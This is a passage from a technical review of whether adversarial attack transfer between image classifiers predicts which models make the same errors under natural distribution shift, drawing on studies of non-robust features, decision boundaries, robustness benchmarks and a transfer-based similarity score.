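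The example works because the camera happens to disturb the measurement that the attacker chose. If the camera disturbed $x_1$ instead, all of these models would lose accuracy, including the one the attack cannot fool. Transfer would then poorly predict which pairs fail together. So the argument holds only if models share non-robust features and natural shifts act on those features often enough to matter among all the other causes of error.

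The most direct evidence comes from *Natural Jammers* (2026), which examines whether non-robust features mislead ordinary models on unmodified photographs. It identifies standard test images on which adversarially trained models do better than ordinary ones, and presents evidence of a mechanism that causes the difference. The existence of such images proves little, since among thousands of photographs one group of models will always beat another on some. The evidence about the cause matters more, but it concerns a standard test set rather than a shifted one. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the account to medical images, where a change of scanner could plausibly disturb patterns too subtle for a doctor to see.

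### Attacks that may not use shared features

Some adversarial examples seem to contain no useful features at all. Preetum Nakkiran made adversarial examples designed not to transfer and found that a network could not learn to classify normal images from them, a result Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls examples of this type adversarial bugs. They weaken inferences from a model's fragility, which may have nothing to do with how the model classifies ordinary inputs. They weaken inferences from transfer less, because Nakkiran's examples lacked both transfer and learnable features, as we would expect if transfer depends on features that models share.

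A rival explanation is that attacks can transfer without a shared misleading cue because of superposition. In superposition, a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so its internal directions for different concepts overlap. Small changes to many concepts at once can then add up to a large change in one of them. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) shows in synthetic settings that this is enough to create adversarial examples, and that models trained on similar data develop similar patterns of overlap, which would explain transfer. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) found that in toy models, changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and vice versa. In ResNet-18, a real image network, it could test only whether robustness affects superposition.

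If superposition is the main cause, an attack that fools two networks shows that they pack their concepts together in similar ways. The networks might still rely on different cues in ordinary photographs, because these seldom push many unrelated concepts slightly in the right combination. Both accounts may be partly true, since a network can use fragile patterns and also store them in overlapping directions.

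Whether similar data lead to similar features may also depend on how the models are trained. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) took non-robust features from networks trained on labelled images and argued that they are useful only under that kind of training. If so, a network trained on labels and one trained to match images with text could learn from the same photographs and still not share these weaknesses, which would help a tester tell pairs of models apart.

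### Close decision boundaries

Features are hard to observe directly. Tramèr and colleagues compared models by their decision boundaries, the places in input space where a model's answer changes. Starting from a test image, they measured how far they had to move in a fixed direction before each model changed its answer. The difference between two models' distances is the gap between their boundaries in that direction. An attack on one model transfers if it goes past that model's boundary by more than the gap.

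They measured the gap between the decision boundaries of a logistic regression, a support vector machine (SVM) and a neural network in three directions from an image: towards an adversarial example, towards the nearest test image from another class, and towards a random input. For most model pairs and directions, the gap was smaller than the distance from the image to the boundary. On MNIST, for instance, the logistic regression's boundary was about 4 units away in the direction of another class, and the other models' boundaries were less than 1 unit from it.

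Adversarial training did little to change this. It increased the average gap between two neural networks' decision boundaries in the adversarial direction from 0.32 to 0.63. An ordinary network's boundary lay 1.64 units from the input, so an attack on it needed to move the input about 2.3 units on average to fool the adversarially trained network as well. The attacks in the experiment moved inputs 5 units.

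Two models whose boundaries are close together in natural directions would share errors. Suppose a shift moves an image towards another class, and one model's boundary is 4 units away while the other's is 4.8. Both models are right if the image moves less than 4 units and wrong if it moves more than 4.8, so they differ only when it lands in between. If shifts move images by widely varying amounts, few images will land in that narrow gap.

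This explains why accurate models might fail together in general, but it does not show that pairs with closer boundaries in adversarial directions also have closer boundaries in natural ones. Tramèr and colleagues report an exception, which suggests that two boundaries can be close in one direction and further apart in another. When the SVM was the source, the gaps in the adversarial directions were much larger, and they suggest this was probably because of how their SVM handled more than two classes.

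Tramèr and colleagues also looked for cases in which transfer fails. In one thought experiment, two models learn from separate halves of the input, so an attack on one half leaves the other model unaffected. A more realistic case used the digits 3 and 7. A linear model and a quadratic model each classified over 98% of them correctly, and adversarial examples transferred between the two more than 60% of the time. The researchers then added a pattern to two central pixels, which had opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7. A linear model can't use this pattern, because neither pixel is informative alone, but a quadratic model can multiply the two. Flipping the sign of these pixels now fooled the quadratic model but not the linear one, and the usual attack on the linear model no longer fooled the quadratic one.

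This case fits the feature argument well. A camera fault that scrambled the two pixels would make the quadratic model fail without affecting the linear one, so the lack of attack transfer would correctly indicate that the two models err on different inputs. But Tramèr and colleagues built the pattern by hand and left open whether any real dataset has a similar property.

### Errors in random noise

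Another line of evidence connects adversarial examples to ordinary error without mentioning features. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, asked how close to an image we should expect to find an error, given how often the model is wrong when random noise covers the image. For a linear model the answer is exact. If Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each pixel makes the model wrong with probability $\mu$, the nearest error lies at distance

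$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is 0.23 away. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the noise itself typically moves it 5.54. An occasional error at that distance therefore implies an error more than 20 times closer.

In tests on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the formula roughly predicted the distance to the nearest error that an attack could find, even though neural networks are not linear. Ford and colleagues also applied a general result, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, to images that already contain noise. For any model with error rate $\mu$ in that noise, at least half of the noisy images lie within distance $d$ of an error. So a model must make almost no errors on noisy images to be safe from small changes to them.

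The result is about single models and synthetic noise. It can be extended to pairs of linear models, where transfer and shared errors both depend on the cosine of the angle between the two models' weights. Suppose two linear models, A and B, are each wrong 1% of the time in the noise above. An attack that moves an image a given distance straight towards A's boundary moves it that distance times the cosine towards B's. The cosine is also the correlation between the noise's effects on the two models. The table shows the consequences.

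| Cosine | Share of A's noise errors that B repeats | Size of attack on A needed to fool B too |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | no size is enough |
| 0.5 | 13% | 0.47 |
| 0.9 | 54% | 0.26 |

An attack of size 0.23 is enough to fool A alone. For such models, a tester could predict shared noise errors from transfer, without adding noise.

Natural shift breaks the connection because, unlike noise, it does not push equally in all directions. A new wildlife camera changes the background, the angle and the light, and leaves most other directions alone. Each model's errors then depend on how strongly it reacts to those few changes, and two models with very similar weights overall can still differ in this. In a related result, Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training improved accuracy on noisy and blurred images but lowered it on images with fog or reduced contrast. On the most severe contrast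 change, the adversarially trained model was right 55% of the time, compared with 85% for the ordinary one. If resistance to attack does not carry over to reduced contrast, a shared weakness to attack may not either.

### A theorem about shared perturbations

The most general theoretical support comes from Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*. They assume that images come from a generator $g$, which draws a list of $d$ random numbers $z$ from a standard normal distribution and turns it into an image $g(z)$. They also assume that the generator is smooth, meaning that a small change in the numbers produces a limited change in the image:

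$$\|g(z) - g(z')\| \le \omega(\|z - z'\|_2)$$

In the simplest case $\omega(t) = Lt$, so the image changes by at most $L$ times as much as the numbers.

Now take two classifiers that give different labels to a share of at most $\delta$ of the generated images. Assume also, to keep the statement simple, that neither gives any one label to more than $\frac{1}{2} - \delta$ of the images. The theorem then gives a lower bound on the share of images for which a single change $v$, no larger than $\eta$, alters both classifiers' answers:

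$$\Pr\left[\exists\, v,\ \|v\|_2 \le \eta,\ \text{that changes both labels}\right] \ge 1 - \sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{2}}\; e^{-\omega^{-1}(\eta)^2/2} - 2\delta$$

Without the last term, this is the bound Fawzi and colleagues prove for a single classifier. Requiring the same change to work on two classifiers therefore lowers the guarantee by only $2\delta$. With $\eta = 2L$, the guarantee is 83% for classifiers that always agree and 73% for classifiers that disagree on 5% of images.

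The proof uses the same isoperimetric inequality as Ford's result. For any label, the images to which neither classifier gives that label make up at least half of the total. In a high-dimensional normal distribution, almost every point lies close to any set that large. So for most images, a small change is enough to make both classifiers give a different label. The $2\delta$ accounts for images on which the two classifiers disagree before any change.

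The theorem assumes that images come from a known generator. Real photographs do not, though Fawzi and colleagues also prove a version of their single-classifier bound for generators that only approximate the data. A change of size $2L$ is small only if $L$ is much smaller than $\sqrt{d}$, because a typical image has size about $\sqrt{d}$ after rescaling. The bound is also loose. On CIFAR-10, it guarantees that changes of up to a tenth of the image's size can alter a classifier's answer on a quarter of images. For a standard network, the changes that actually did so were about 20 times smaller when the altered image had to be one the generator could produce, and smaller still without that restriction. The theorem therefore makes transfer unsurprising but does not predict the rates measured in experiments.

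### From transfer back to agreement

The theorem proves that if two models agree, they share perturbations. The argument about shared errors depends on the converse, which the theorem does not prove.

The more accurate the models, the less the theorem distinguishes pairs that share their errors from pairs that share none. With $\eta = 2L$ and every model wrong 5% of the time, it guarantees shared perturbations on 83% of images for a pair that makes the same errors with the same wrong labels ($\delta = 0$, κ = 1), and on 63% for a pair whose errors never coincide ($\delta = 0.10$, κ slightly below zero). If every model is wrong 1% of the time, the guarantees are 83% and 79%. These are lower bounds, so the actual rates could be equal, or even higher for the pair whose errors never coincide.

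Tramèr and colleagues moved images of the digits 3 and 7 a fixed distance towards the other digit, along the line between the average 3 and the average 7, without using any model. This lowered accuracy from over 98% to 39% for a linear model, 51% for a quadratic one, 43% for a fully connected network and 76% for a convolutional one. A change that fools every accurate model to some extent cannot show which of them make the same mistakes.

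The theorem does let us infer that models disagree if shared perturbations are rare enough. If its assumptions hold and only 63% of images have a shared perturbation of size $2L$, the models must disagree on at least 10% of images. With two classes and known accuracies, more disagreement means fewer joint errors. But a tester cannot easily use this, because a low transfer rate does not show that shared perturbations are rare. An attack on one model searches only for changes that fool that model. In the example with the two central pixels, neither model's adversarial examples fooled the other, yet adding the two changes together fooled both.

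### Why transfer might still distinguish pairs

Defenders of the argument can reply that measured transfer rates vary widely, even between accurate models. In the benchmark of Wang and colleagues, images made with one attack on ResNet-50 fooled VGG-16 four times as often as they fooled ViT, and transfer also varies widely across a collection of 69 image classifiers. The theorem is compatible with this, because it only establishes that a shared perturbation exists. The transfer rate measures how often an attack designed using one model finds a change that also works on another, which can depend on how similar the two models are.

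Transfer rates also vary for reasons that have less to do with what two particular models share. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Controllable Non-transferability* (2020) cites earlier work in which attacks transferred better between models with similar architectures, but also between models with high test accuracy. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) found that attacks made on adversarially trained models fool ordinary models more often than attacks made on ordinary ones do, and suggests that robust features are more universal. If a source model's attacks fool nearly every target, its high transfer rates are weak evidence about any one pair.

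By contrast, transfer from ordinary networks may distinguish pairs of models well, but only by a few features that a natural shift may not affect. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021) compared how well attacks carry over to another network's internal features as well as to its final answer. Attacks from slightly robust networks carried over to these features better than attacks from ordinary or highly robust ones. An attack from an ordinary network may therefore rely on a few very vulnerable features that not every model has.

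Transfer can predict error overlap only if that overlap also varies between pairs of models. The evidence that it does is mixed. κ barely varied among the ResNet-18 variants that Meding and colleagues tested, but Kim and colleagues found clear differences between pairs of language models.

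## The case that adversarial weakness and natural error are separate properties

On the opposing view, attacks exploit subtle patterns that natural shifts rarely disturb, while these shifts cause errors when models rely on coarser cues, such as the lake behind a water bird. If so, whether two models share adversarial weaknesses might not predict whether they fail on the same photographs.

### Resistance to attack and accuracy under natural shift

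The main evidence comes from the 204 ImageNet models that Taori and colleagues tested. Of these, 78 were trained in the ordinary way and 86 had some intervention meant to make them robust, such as adversarial training or altered training images. Most of the others were trained on far more data than ImageNet provides. Taori and colleagues measured the models' accuracy under adversarial attack, under 38 kinds of image corruption, and on seven natural shifts.

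Accuracy on shifted images is a poor measure of robustness, because a model that is better on ordinary images is usually better on shifted ones too. Suppose one model falls from 80% to 75% and another from 90% to 76%. The second is still slightly ahead, but the first loses much less. Taori and colleagues therefore plotted the 78 ordinary models' accuracy on shifted images against their accuracy on standard ones, rescaled the axes so that the relation was close to a straight line, and fitted that line. A model's effective robustness is its distance above the line:

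$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

Here $\mathrm{acc}_1$ and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ are the accuracies of model $f$ on the standard and shifted images, and $\beta$ gives the shifted accuracy the line predicts. The line fits ImageNetV2 almost perfectly ($r^2 = 1.00$) and ObjectNet nearly as well (0.95), so an ordinary model has effective robustness close to zero.

Taori and colleagues then tested whether, among models with an intervention or extra data, those that withstood synthetic changes also had more effective robustness under natural shift. The table gives the correlations for four natural shifts, the last two of which consist of single frames from videos.

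| Natural shift | Correlation with robustness to corruption | Correlation with robustness to attack |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.24 | −0.05 |
| ObjectNet | −0.01 | −0.26 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| YTBB-Robust | 0.52 | 0.36 |

The correlations range from −0.26 to 0.61, with the highest for corruption. The highest for adversarial attacks is 0.36, which would account for about 13% of the variation between models. The two video sets are also small, with 1,109 and 2,530 images, and the YTBB categories match ImageNet's poorly.

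Adversarial training did help on shifts that resemble an attack. In two tests, a model sees up to 20 neighbouring video frames that look nearly identical to a person, and it fails if it mislabels any of them. Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 and 4.9 percentage points on these tests. But they had lost so much ordinary accuracy that the adversarially trained ResNet-50s did worse than an ordinary ResNet-50, by 8.5 and 0.7 points on average. Adversarial training was more useful on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects. One adversarially trained model there had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and was 5.7 points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart. Renditions lose much of an object's natural texture, which may explain why a model that depends less on fine detail does well on them.

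The finding is best established for ImageNet classifiers from 2020 and earlier. Djolonga and colleagues tested 40 models on the same natural shifts at about the same time and, according to Taori and colleagues, reached similar conclusions. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports 100,000 experiments, in which altered training images and pre-training improved accuracy under shift, while more complex models helped little. These results fit Taori and colleagues' finding that varied training data was the only broadly useful intervention, but the experiments do not repeat their comparison with adversarial attacks. The correlations may differ for newer models pre-trained on huge collections of captioned web images.

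### How adversarial training can make natural performance worse

Resistance to attack can even lower natural accuracy. In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi offer an explanation based on the difference between core features, which determine the label, and spurious features, which merely accompany it in the training data. For example, a bird's beak is a core feature, while the lake behind it is spurious. If a model uses both, an attacker with a limited budget has more to change, so adversarial training can increase the model's reliance on spurious features.

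They proved a version of this for linear regression on normally distributed data. If a model with weights $\theta$ has an ordinary mean squared error of $\sigma_\theta^2$, and the attacker can move the input by at most $\epsilon$, adversarial training minimises

$$\left(1-\tfrac{2}{\pi}\right)\sigma_\theta^2 + \left(\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,\sigma_\theta + \epsilon\,\|\theta\|_q\right)^2$$

The loss grows with the ordinary error and with the size of the weights, $\|\theta\|_q$. That size is the Euclidean length of the weights when the attacker's limit applies to the Euclidean length of the whole change (an $\ell_2$ attack), and the sum of their absolute values when the limit applies to each pixel separately (an $\ell_\infty$ attack).

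Adversarial training can favor a model that does worse under natural shift. Suppose the quantity to predict equals a core measurement, and a background measurement always equals the core measurement in the training data. A model that puts a weight of 1 on the core then predicts as well as one that puts 0.5 on each measurement. An $\ell_2$ attack can shift the first model's output by $\epsilon$ but the second's by only $0.71\epsilon$, so adversarial training favors the second. If the background later varies independently of the core, the second model's mean squared error rises from zero to half the variance of the quantity it predicts, while the first model's stays at zero. An $\ell_\infty$ attack can shift both outputs by $\epsilon$, so adversarial training against it does not favor the second model. But if the background values are three times as large, a weight of 1/3 on the background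 alone predicts equally well in training, and the $\ell_\infty$ attack can shift the output by only $\epsilon/3$, so adversarial training again favors using the background.

To test the theory, Moayeri and colleagues compared twenty adversarially trained ResNets with ordinary ones. On corrupted ImageNet photographs, accuracy fell in proportion to standard accuracy. On ObjectNet, where people photographed household objects in their own homes, the adversarially trained models lost more accuracy than their standard accuracy predicted. This agrees with the negative correlation for ObjectNet in the table. But ObjectNet also changes the angle and rotation of the objects, so the result does not isolate the effect of the background.

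Adversarial training can make a model lose more accuracy when backgrounds change. Moayeri and colleagues tested this on ImageNet-9, a set of composite images that places objects on new backgrounds, taken either from other images of the same class or from images chosen at random. Random backgrounds caused a relative drop in accuracy of 9.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 18.9% for a ResNet-50 trained against the strongest $\ell_2$ attacks. Nine of the ten models trained against $\ell_2$ attacks lost more accuracy than the ordinary models, but only five of the ten trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks did. On Waterbirds, a set of composite pictures in which 95% of training birds appear on the expected background, the counts were ten of ten for $\ell_2$ and six of ten for $\ell_\infty$. The evidence for this effect is therefore strong for $\ell_2$ training but close to evenly split for $\ell_\infty$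 training.

Later theory also makes the effect conditional. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) describes data in which a core and a spurious feature each form two overlapping clusters. Suppose either feature alone would give 84% accuracy, and a linear model gives the spurious feature half as much weight as the core one. By their formula, the model is right 91% of the time when the features agree and 67% when they conflict. If the features agree in 95% of training cases, the model is right 90% of the time. If they agree in only half of later cases, its accuracy is 79%, below the 84% of a model that uses only the core feature. Wang, Pan and Wang found that training on images altered by an $\ell_\infty$ attack can reduce the weight on the spurious feature when the correlation is moderate. When the correlation is very strong, this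 happens only if the core feature is easy to learn. Their experiments used synthetic data.

Training data may also matter more than training method. *Corner Cases* (2025) cites earlier work that ranked ImageNet images by their spurious cues and found that a model's reliance on such cues depended more on the data than on the method.

In one experiment, Moayeri and colleagues tinted CIFAR-10 images slightly red or green so that the tint helped to predict the class. Models trained with a more reliable tint were more accurate under attack, as long as the test images kept the tint. A model can therefore rely on a cue that makes it harder to attack and still fail when that cue changes. If two models relied on the same cue, they would tend to make the same mistakes under a shift that changed it, and small attacks might not reveal their shared reliance.

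### What else determines a transfer rate

The training of the source model strongly affects a transfer rate. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, use two properties to explain why attacks from slightly robust models transfer better than attacks from highly robust ones. The first is the source's smoothness, which is greater the less its gradient changes as the input moves. They measure it by the curvature of the loss. An attack on a jagged model follows local quirks that other models lack. The second is gradient similarity, the cosine of the angle between the directions in which the two models' losses rise fastest:

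$$S = \frac{\nabla_x \ell_A \cdot \nabla_x \ell_B}{\|\nabla_x \ell_A\|\,\|\nabla_x \ell_B\|}$$

Here $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ are the two models' losses on the same image. Gradient similarity depends on both models, while smoothness depends only on the source model. Zhang and colleagues derive a lower bound on the probability of transfer that increases with both gradient similarity and smoothness.

Adversarial training makes a model smoother but also makes its gradients less similar to those of ordinary models. When training uses weak attacks, smoothness improves quickly and gradient similarity declines slowly, so transfer rises. With stronger attacks, the model is already smooth and similarity keeps declining, so transfer falls.

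Zhang and colleagues varied only the training of the source model, a ResNet-18, and used it to attack CIFAR-10 images, changing each pixel by at most 8/255. The table shows how often the attacks fooled four target models. CutMix pastes a piece of one training picture into another and mixes their labels. The last row combines two methods that make a model smoother.

| Source's training | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | DenseNet-121 |
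|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong CutMix | 19.5% | 15.7% | 18.7% | 22.6% |
| Ordinary | 79.9% | 71.4% | 80.1% | 93.0% |
| Adversarial | 87.8% | 82.7% | 84.7% | 92.2% |
| Two smoothing methods | 98.6% | 96.6% | 98.3% | 99.9% |

The targets are the same in every row, but the rate for ResNet-50 rises from 19.5% to 98.6%. The rates for targeted attacks vary even more, from 2.8% to 85.5% for the same target. The rate also depends on the limit. With ordinary training, it is 54.3% for ResNet-50 at half the limit and 92.8% at twice the limit.

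The source's errors on ordinary images probably change much less than its transfer rate, which goes from a fifth to nearly all of the images. Meding and colleagues found κ, a measure of error overlap, near 0.7 for ResNet-18 networks trained in many different ways, although CutMix was not among the changes reported here. If κ barely moves while the transfer rate changes this much, the raw transfer rate can't be a good measure of error overlap.

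Comparisons within each row are more reassuring. VGG-16 was the hardest target for all sixteen kinds of source that Zhang and colleagues tested at this limit, and DenseNet-121 was the easiest for fifteen. How the source was trained mostly changes the overall transfer rate and has little effect on the order of the targets. Comparing several targets with the same source can therefore remove much of the problem. But DenseNet-121 may be easy to fool from any source, so this doesn't show that it is the target most similar to ResNet-18.

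Whether an attack transfers also depends on what the attacker changes. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) reports that attacks on the input often transfer, whereas attacks on a model's internal representation, the numbers it computes from the input, usually do not. The paper's proof uses two networks that compute exactly the same function, but with the internal numbers of one rotated relative to the other's. Any change to the input affects both outputs identically, but the same change to their internal numbers generally affects them differently. If the rotation is random and the representation has 512 dimensions, a change designed for the first network typically has about 3.5% as much effect on the second, and is as likely to push its output in the wrong direction as in the right one.

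Experiments also support this view. Gupta and colleagues trained ten ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random seed. Attacks on the images fooled the other networks almost as often as the network they were designed for, while attacks on the inner layers transferred much less. The researchers found a similar contrast in language models, except between models fine-tuned from the same starting model, whose representations remained closely aligned.

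This result weakens the case for testing similarity with internal attacks, but not the proposed link between transfer and correlated errors. The two networks in the proof make the same mistakes on every input, so a tester who tried only internal attacks would wrongly conclude that they have little in common. An input attack would correctly indicate that they are alike. However, the proof covers only networks that compute exactly the same function, and does not show how transfer declines as two functions diverge.

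### Changes that ordinary data never contain

Natural images occupy a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values. Zhang and colleagues describe a long-held belief that natural images lie on a thin surface within that space and that adversarial examples lie just off it. If so, attacks test models on inputs that no photograph would produce.

Linear models show how separate the two properties could be. Suppose natural inputs vary along only some directions. Each model's weights then have a part along those directions and a part at right angles to them. The second part has no effect on natural inputs, but an attacker can use it. Suppose the first part has length 1 and the second has length 10, and model A's output is 1 away from its boundary. An attack of size 0.1 is then enough to fool A.

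Model B has the same first part as A, but its second part is at right angles to A's. B gives the same answer as A on every natural input, so they make all the same errors there, but the attack on A would have to be about 100 times larger to fool B. Model C has the same second part as A but an unrelated first part. The attack has 99% as much effect on C as on A, although A's and C's errors on natural inputs are unrelated.

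This argument has two problems as an account of real networks. First, gradient descent in a linear model only changes the weights along directions that occur in the training data. The rest of the weight vector would keep its random starting values, which in a space with many dimensions are nearly at right angles from one model to the next. Attacks that used this part would rarely transfer between independently trained models, yet attacks did transfer between Szegedy and colleagues' networks. Transferable attacks must therefore exploit something that both models get from the data or a common architecture. Second, a natural shift can also move inputs in directions absent from the training data. A new scanner may add a faint pattern that no training slide contained, and models that agreed on every old slide may then disagree. Zhang and colleagues also cite studies in which some adversarial examples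 lie on the surface of natural images, so the separation is at most partial.

Natural errors often come from hard or ambiguous items, which many models miss regardless of their weaknesses to attack. For example, *Natural Jammers* reports that an ordinary ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one missed the same 9,787 of the 50,000 standard ImageNet test images. If their errors were unrelated, they would have shared about 3,500. The ordinary model alone missed another 2,140 images, and the adversarially trained model alone missed another 5,002. The adversarially trained model therefore repeated 82% of the ordinary model's errors.

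The paper reports the same counts for models trained against attacks of different sizes. The table gives κ between each of these models and the ordinary ResNet-50, along with the highest κ their accuracies allow.

| Size of $\ell_2$ attack in training | Accuracy | κ with the ordinary model | Highest possible κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73.2% | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 70.4% | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 62.8% | 0.53 | 0.69 |

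κ falls as the training attacks become stronger, but so does its ceiling, and the observed value stays at about three quarters of the maximum throughout. A change in training that greatly alters a model's weakness to attack seems to alter its overlap with an ordinary model mainly by lowering its accuracy. This is the best support for the view that the two properties are separate. It concerns ordinary test images rather than a shift, and the counts come without transfer rates for the same pairs.

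### How often models fail and which inputs they fail on

The robustness studies compare how often individual models fail. Whether shared adversarial weaknesses predict shared errors depends on which inputs each pair of models fails on. In a collection of models, failure rates under adversarial attack and natural shift can be strongly linked while shared adversarial weaknesses don't predict shared errors, or the reverse.

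Suppose four models each classify 70% of shifted photographs correctly. A and B miss the same 30%. C and D also share all their errors, but these overlap with A and B's only as much as chance predicts. Attacks transfer within each pair but not between pairs, so transfer predicts shared errors perfectly. But because all four models have the same accuracy, a study that scores them one at a time will find no relation between resistance to attack and natural accuracy, even if some models are much harder to attack than others.

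Conversely, resistance to attack could predict natural accuracy perfectly across a set of models whose shared errors all come from hard images. Transfer would then not help predict which pairs of models fail together once accuracy is taken into account. The correlations reported by Taori and colleagues and the results of Moayeri and colleagues are compatible with either case.

Their results do count against the proposed cause of a link. If natural shifts reduced accuracy mostly through non-robust features, models that rely less on those features should lose less accuracy, but they don't on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet. A defender of the link can answer that adversarial training removes useful cues along with misleading ones. In the *Natural Jammers* counts, the model trained against attacks of size 1 got 2,140 images right that the ordinary model missed, and missed 5,002 that the ordinary model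 got right. A comparison of accuracies would show only the net loss of 2,862. A non-robust cue may have misled the ordinary model on some of the 2,140 images, and those are the errors that adversarial transfer might predict.

These errors make up at most about 18% of the ordinary model's errors by this rough count. The evidence that fine detail causes them is also mixed. When the researchers filtered the fine detail out of these images, the ordinary model got 31.8% of them right. But it had originally missed every image in this set, so its accuracy could not fall, and almost any change would correct some borderline cases. The same filter made the model miss 14.9% of the images that both models had originally classified correctly.

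These errors also seem unstable. Cropping 2% from the edges of the photographs removed about a third of the images from the set, but others replaced them and its size hardly changed. Transplanting fine detail from one of these images into another photograph transferred the wrong label only 0.17% of the time. If such mistakes depend on the exact combination of fine detail and photograph, two models could both be sensitive to fine detail and still misclassify different photographs.

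The case for separate properties therefore limits how strong the link between transfer and shared errors could be, but does not rule one out. Even if hard images account for most of the errors that any two models share, a modest contribution from shared non-robust features could still affect which pairs share more errors than others.

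## Whether transfer tracks joint errors in image classifiers

Testing whether transfer predicts which models fail together requires measuring both on the same pairs of models. Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022) came close in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, though on ordinary test images rather than shifted ones. They used transfer to measure how alike two image classifiers are, even when the networks have very different designs. They then tested whether pairs with a high transfer rate gain less from averaging their predictions, as we would expect if such pairs share more errors.

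### A similarity score based on transfer

The score is called Similarity by Attack Transferability, or SAT. For two models A and B, start with the set $X_{AB}$ of test images that both classify correctly. From each image $x$, make one adversarial example $x_A$ against A and another, $x_B$, against B. Then count how often each model mislabels the examples made against the other:

$$\mathrm{SAT}(A,B) = \ln\left[\max\left\{\varepsilon_s,\ \frac{100}{2|X_{AB}|}\sum_{x \in X_{AB}} \Big(\mathbb{I}[A(x_B) \ne y] + \mathbb{I}[B(x_A) \ne y]\Big)\right\}\right]$$

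Here $y$ is the correct label, $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and $\varepsilon_s$ is a small number that keeps the logarithm defined when nothing transfers. Suppose models A and B both classify the same 4,000 images correctly. Attacks made on B fool A on 600 of these images, and attacks made on A fool B on 800. The average transfer rate is 1,400 out of 8,000, or 17.5%, and the score is ln 17.5 = 2.86. The highest possible score is ln 100 = 4.61. Because of the logarithm, doubling the rate adds the same amount to the score whether the rate rises from 10% to 20% or from 40% to 80%.

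The transfer score is computed only on images that both models classify correctly. If it correlates with shared natural errors, the correlation cannot come from the same images entering both measurements.

Hwang and colleagues computed the score for every pair among 69 ImageNet classifiers from a public library, including convolutional networks, transformers and mixtures of the two. They excluded models trained on extra data or trained to copy another model. All the classifiers had an accuracy between 79% and 83%, so differences in accuracy alone are unlikely to produce a link between transfer and joint errors. The researchers attacked each of 5,000 test images with 50 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the fast gradient sign step and keeps the total change to each pixel within a limit, here 8/255.

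Two checks suggest that the score is stable. The transfer rate for one pair of models, measured on ten different samples of images, had a standard deviation of 1.88 percentage points when each sample had 500 images and 0.77 points when it had 5,000. The scores for eight of the models were also recomputed with other attacks. The scores from PGD correlated at 0.98 with those from AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks. The choice of attack therefore changes the transfer rates but mostly preserves the order of the pairs.

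A tester who can compute gradients for only one of the two models can measure transfer in only one direction. This one-way score correlated at 0.82 with the full score, so it accounts for about two thirds of the variation in the full score between pairs.

The table gives the average scores for groups of models that differ in one respect. The percentages are these averages converted back from logarithms, so they are a little lower than the ordinary average of the transfer rates.

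| What differs between the models | ResNet-50 | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 4.23 (69%) | 4.21 (67%) |
| Learning rate and similar settings | 4.05 (57%) | 4.22 (68%) |
| Training regime | 3.27 (26%) | 3.44 (31%) |
| Architecture (all 69 models) | 2.73 (15%) | 2.73 (15%) |

"Training regime" covers larger changes, such as mixing training images together or learning partly from unlabelled ones. These changes made models less alike than changing the initial weights did, but more alike than models with different architectures. In a regression on 13 design features, the basic type of network mattered most, followed by choices such as how its first layer processes the image.

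Error overlap seems to vary much less, since κ barely moved when Meding and colleagues made the same kinds of change to other networks.

Training may also matter more than the table implies. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* reports that attacks transfer poorly between networks with different learning objectives, such as predicting labels, telling images apart or filling in hidden parts of an image. Hwang and colleagues included three self-supervised methods among their ViT-S models, and the group still averaged 31%. The difference may come from the kind of attack. Hwang and colleagues' attacks made finished classifiers choose the wrong label, while those in the other paper targeted each network's own learning objective. The first kind is more relevant to a buyer comparing two finished classifiers.

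### The gain from averaging two models

Hwang and colleagues measured the benefit of combining models by the share of errors it removes. If two models are wrong on 20% and 18% of images, their average error rate is 19%. If averaging their output scores before choosing a label gives an error rate of 17.5%, the gain is 1 − 17.5/19, or about 8%, which is close to the 7.78% gained by two models picked at random.

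Across all 2,346 pairs, the correlation between the similarity score and the gain was −0.32. Pairs whose attacks transferred more tended to gain less, as expected if transfer and joint errors are linked, but the similarity score accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the gain.

The score is better at identifying redundant pairs than at finding unusually good ones. Hwang and colleagues used it to sort the 69 models into ten clusters. Two models from the same cluster gained 7.13%, and two from different clusters gained 7.84%, barely more than the 7.78% for random pairs. Five models gained 12.58% when they came from one cluster, 14.11% when they came from five clusters and 14.01% when chosen at random. Random choice does nearly as well because it seldom picks two models from the same cluster. By a count of the published clusters, only 223 of the 2,346 pairs (about 10%) share one.

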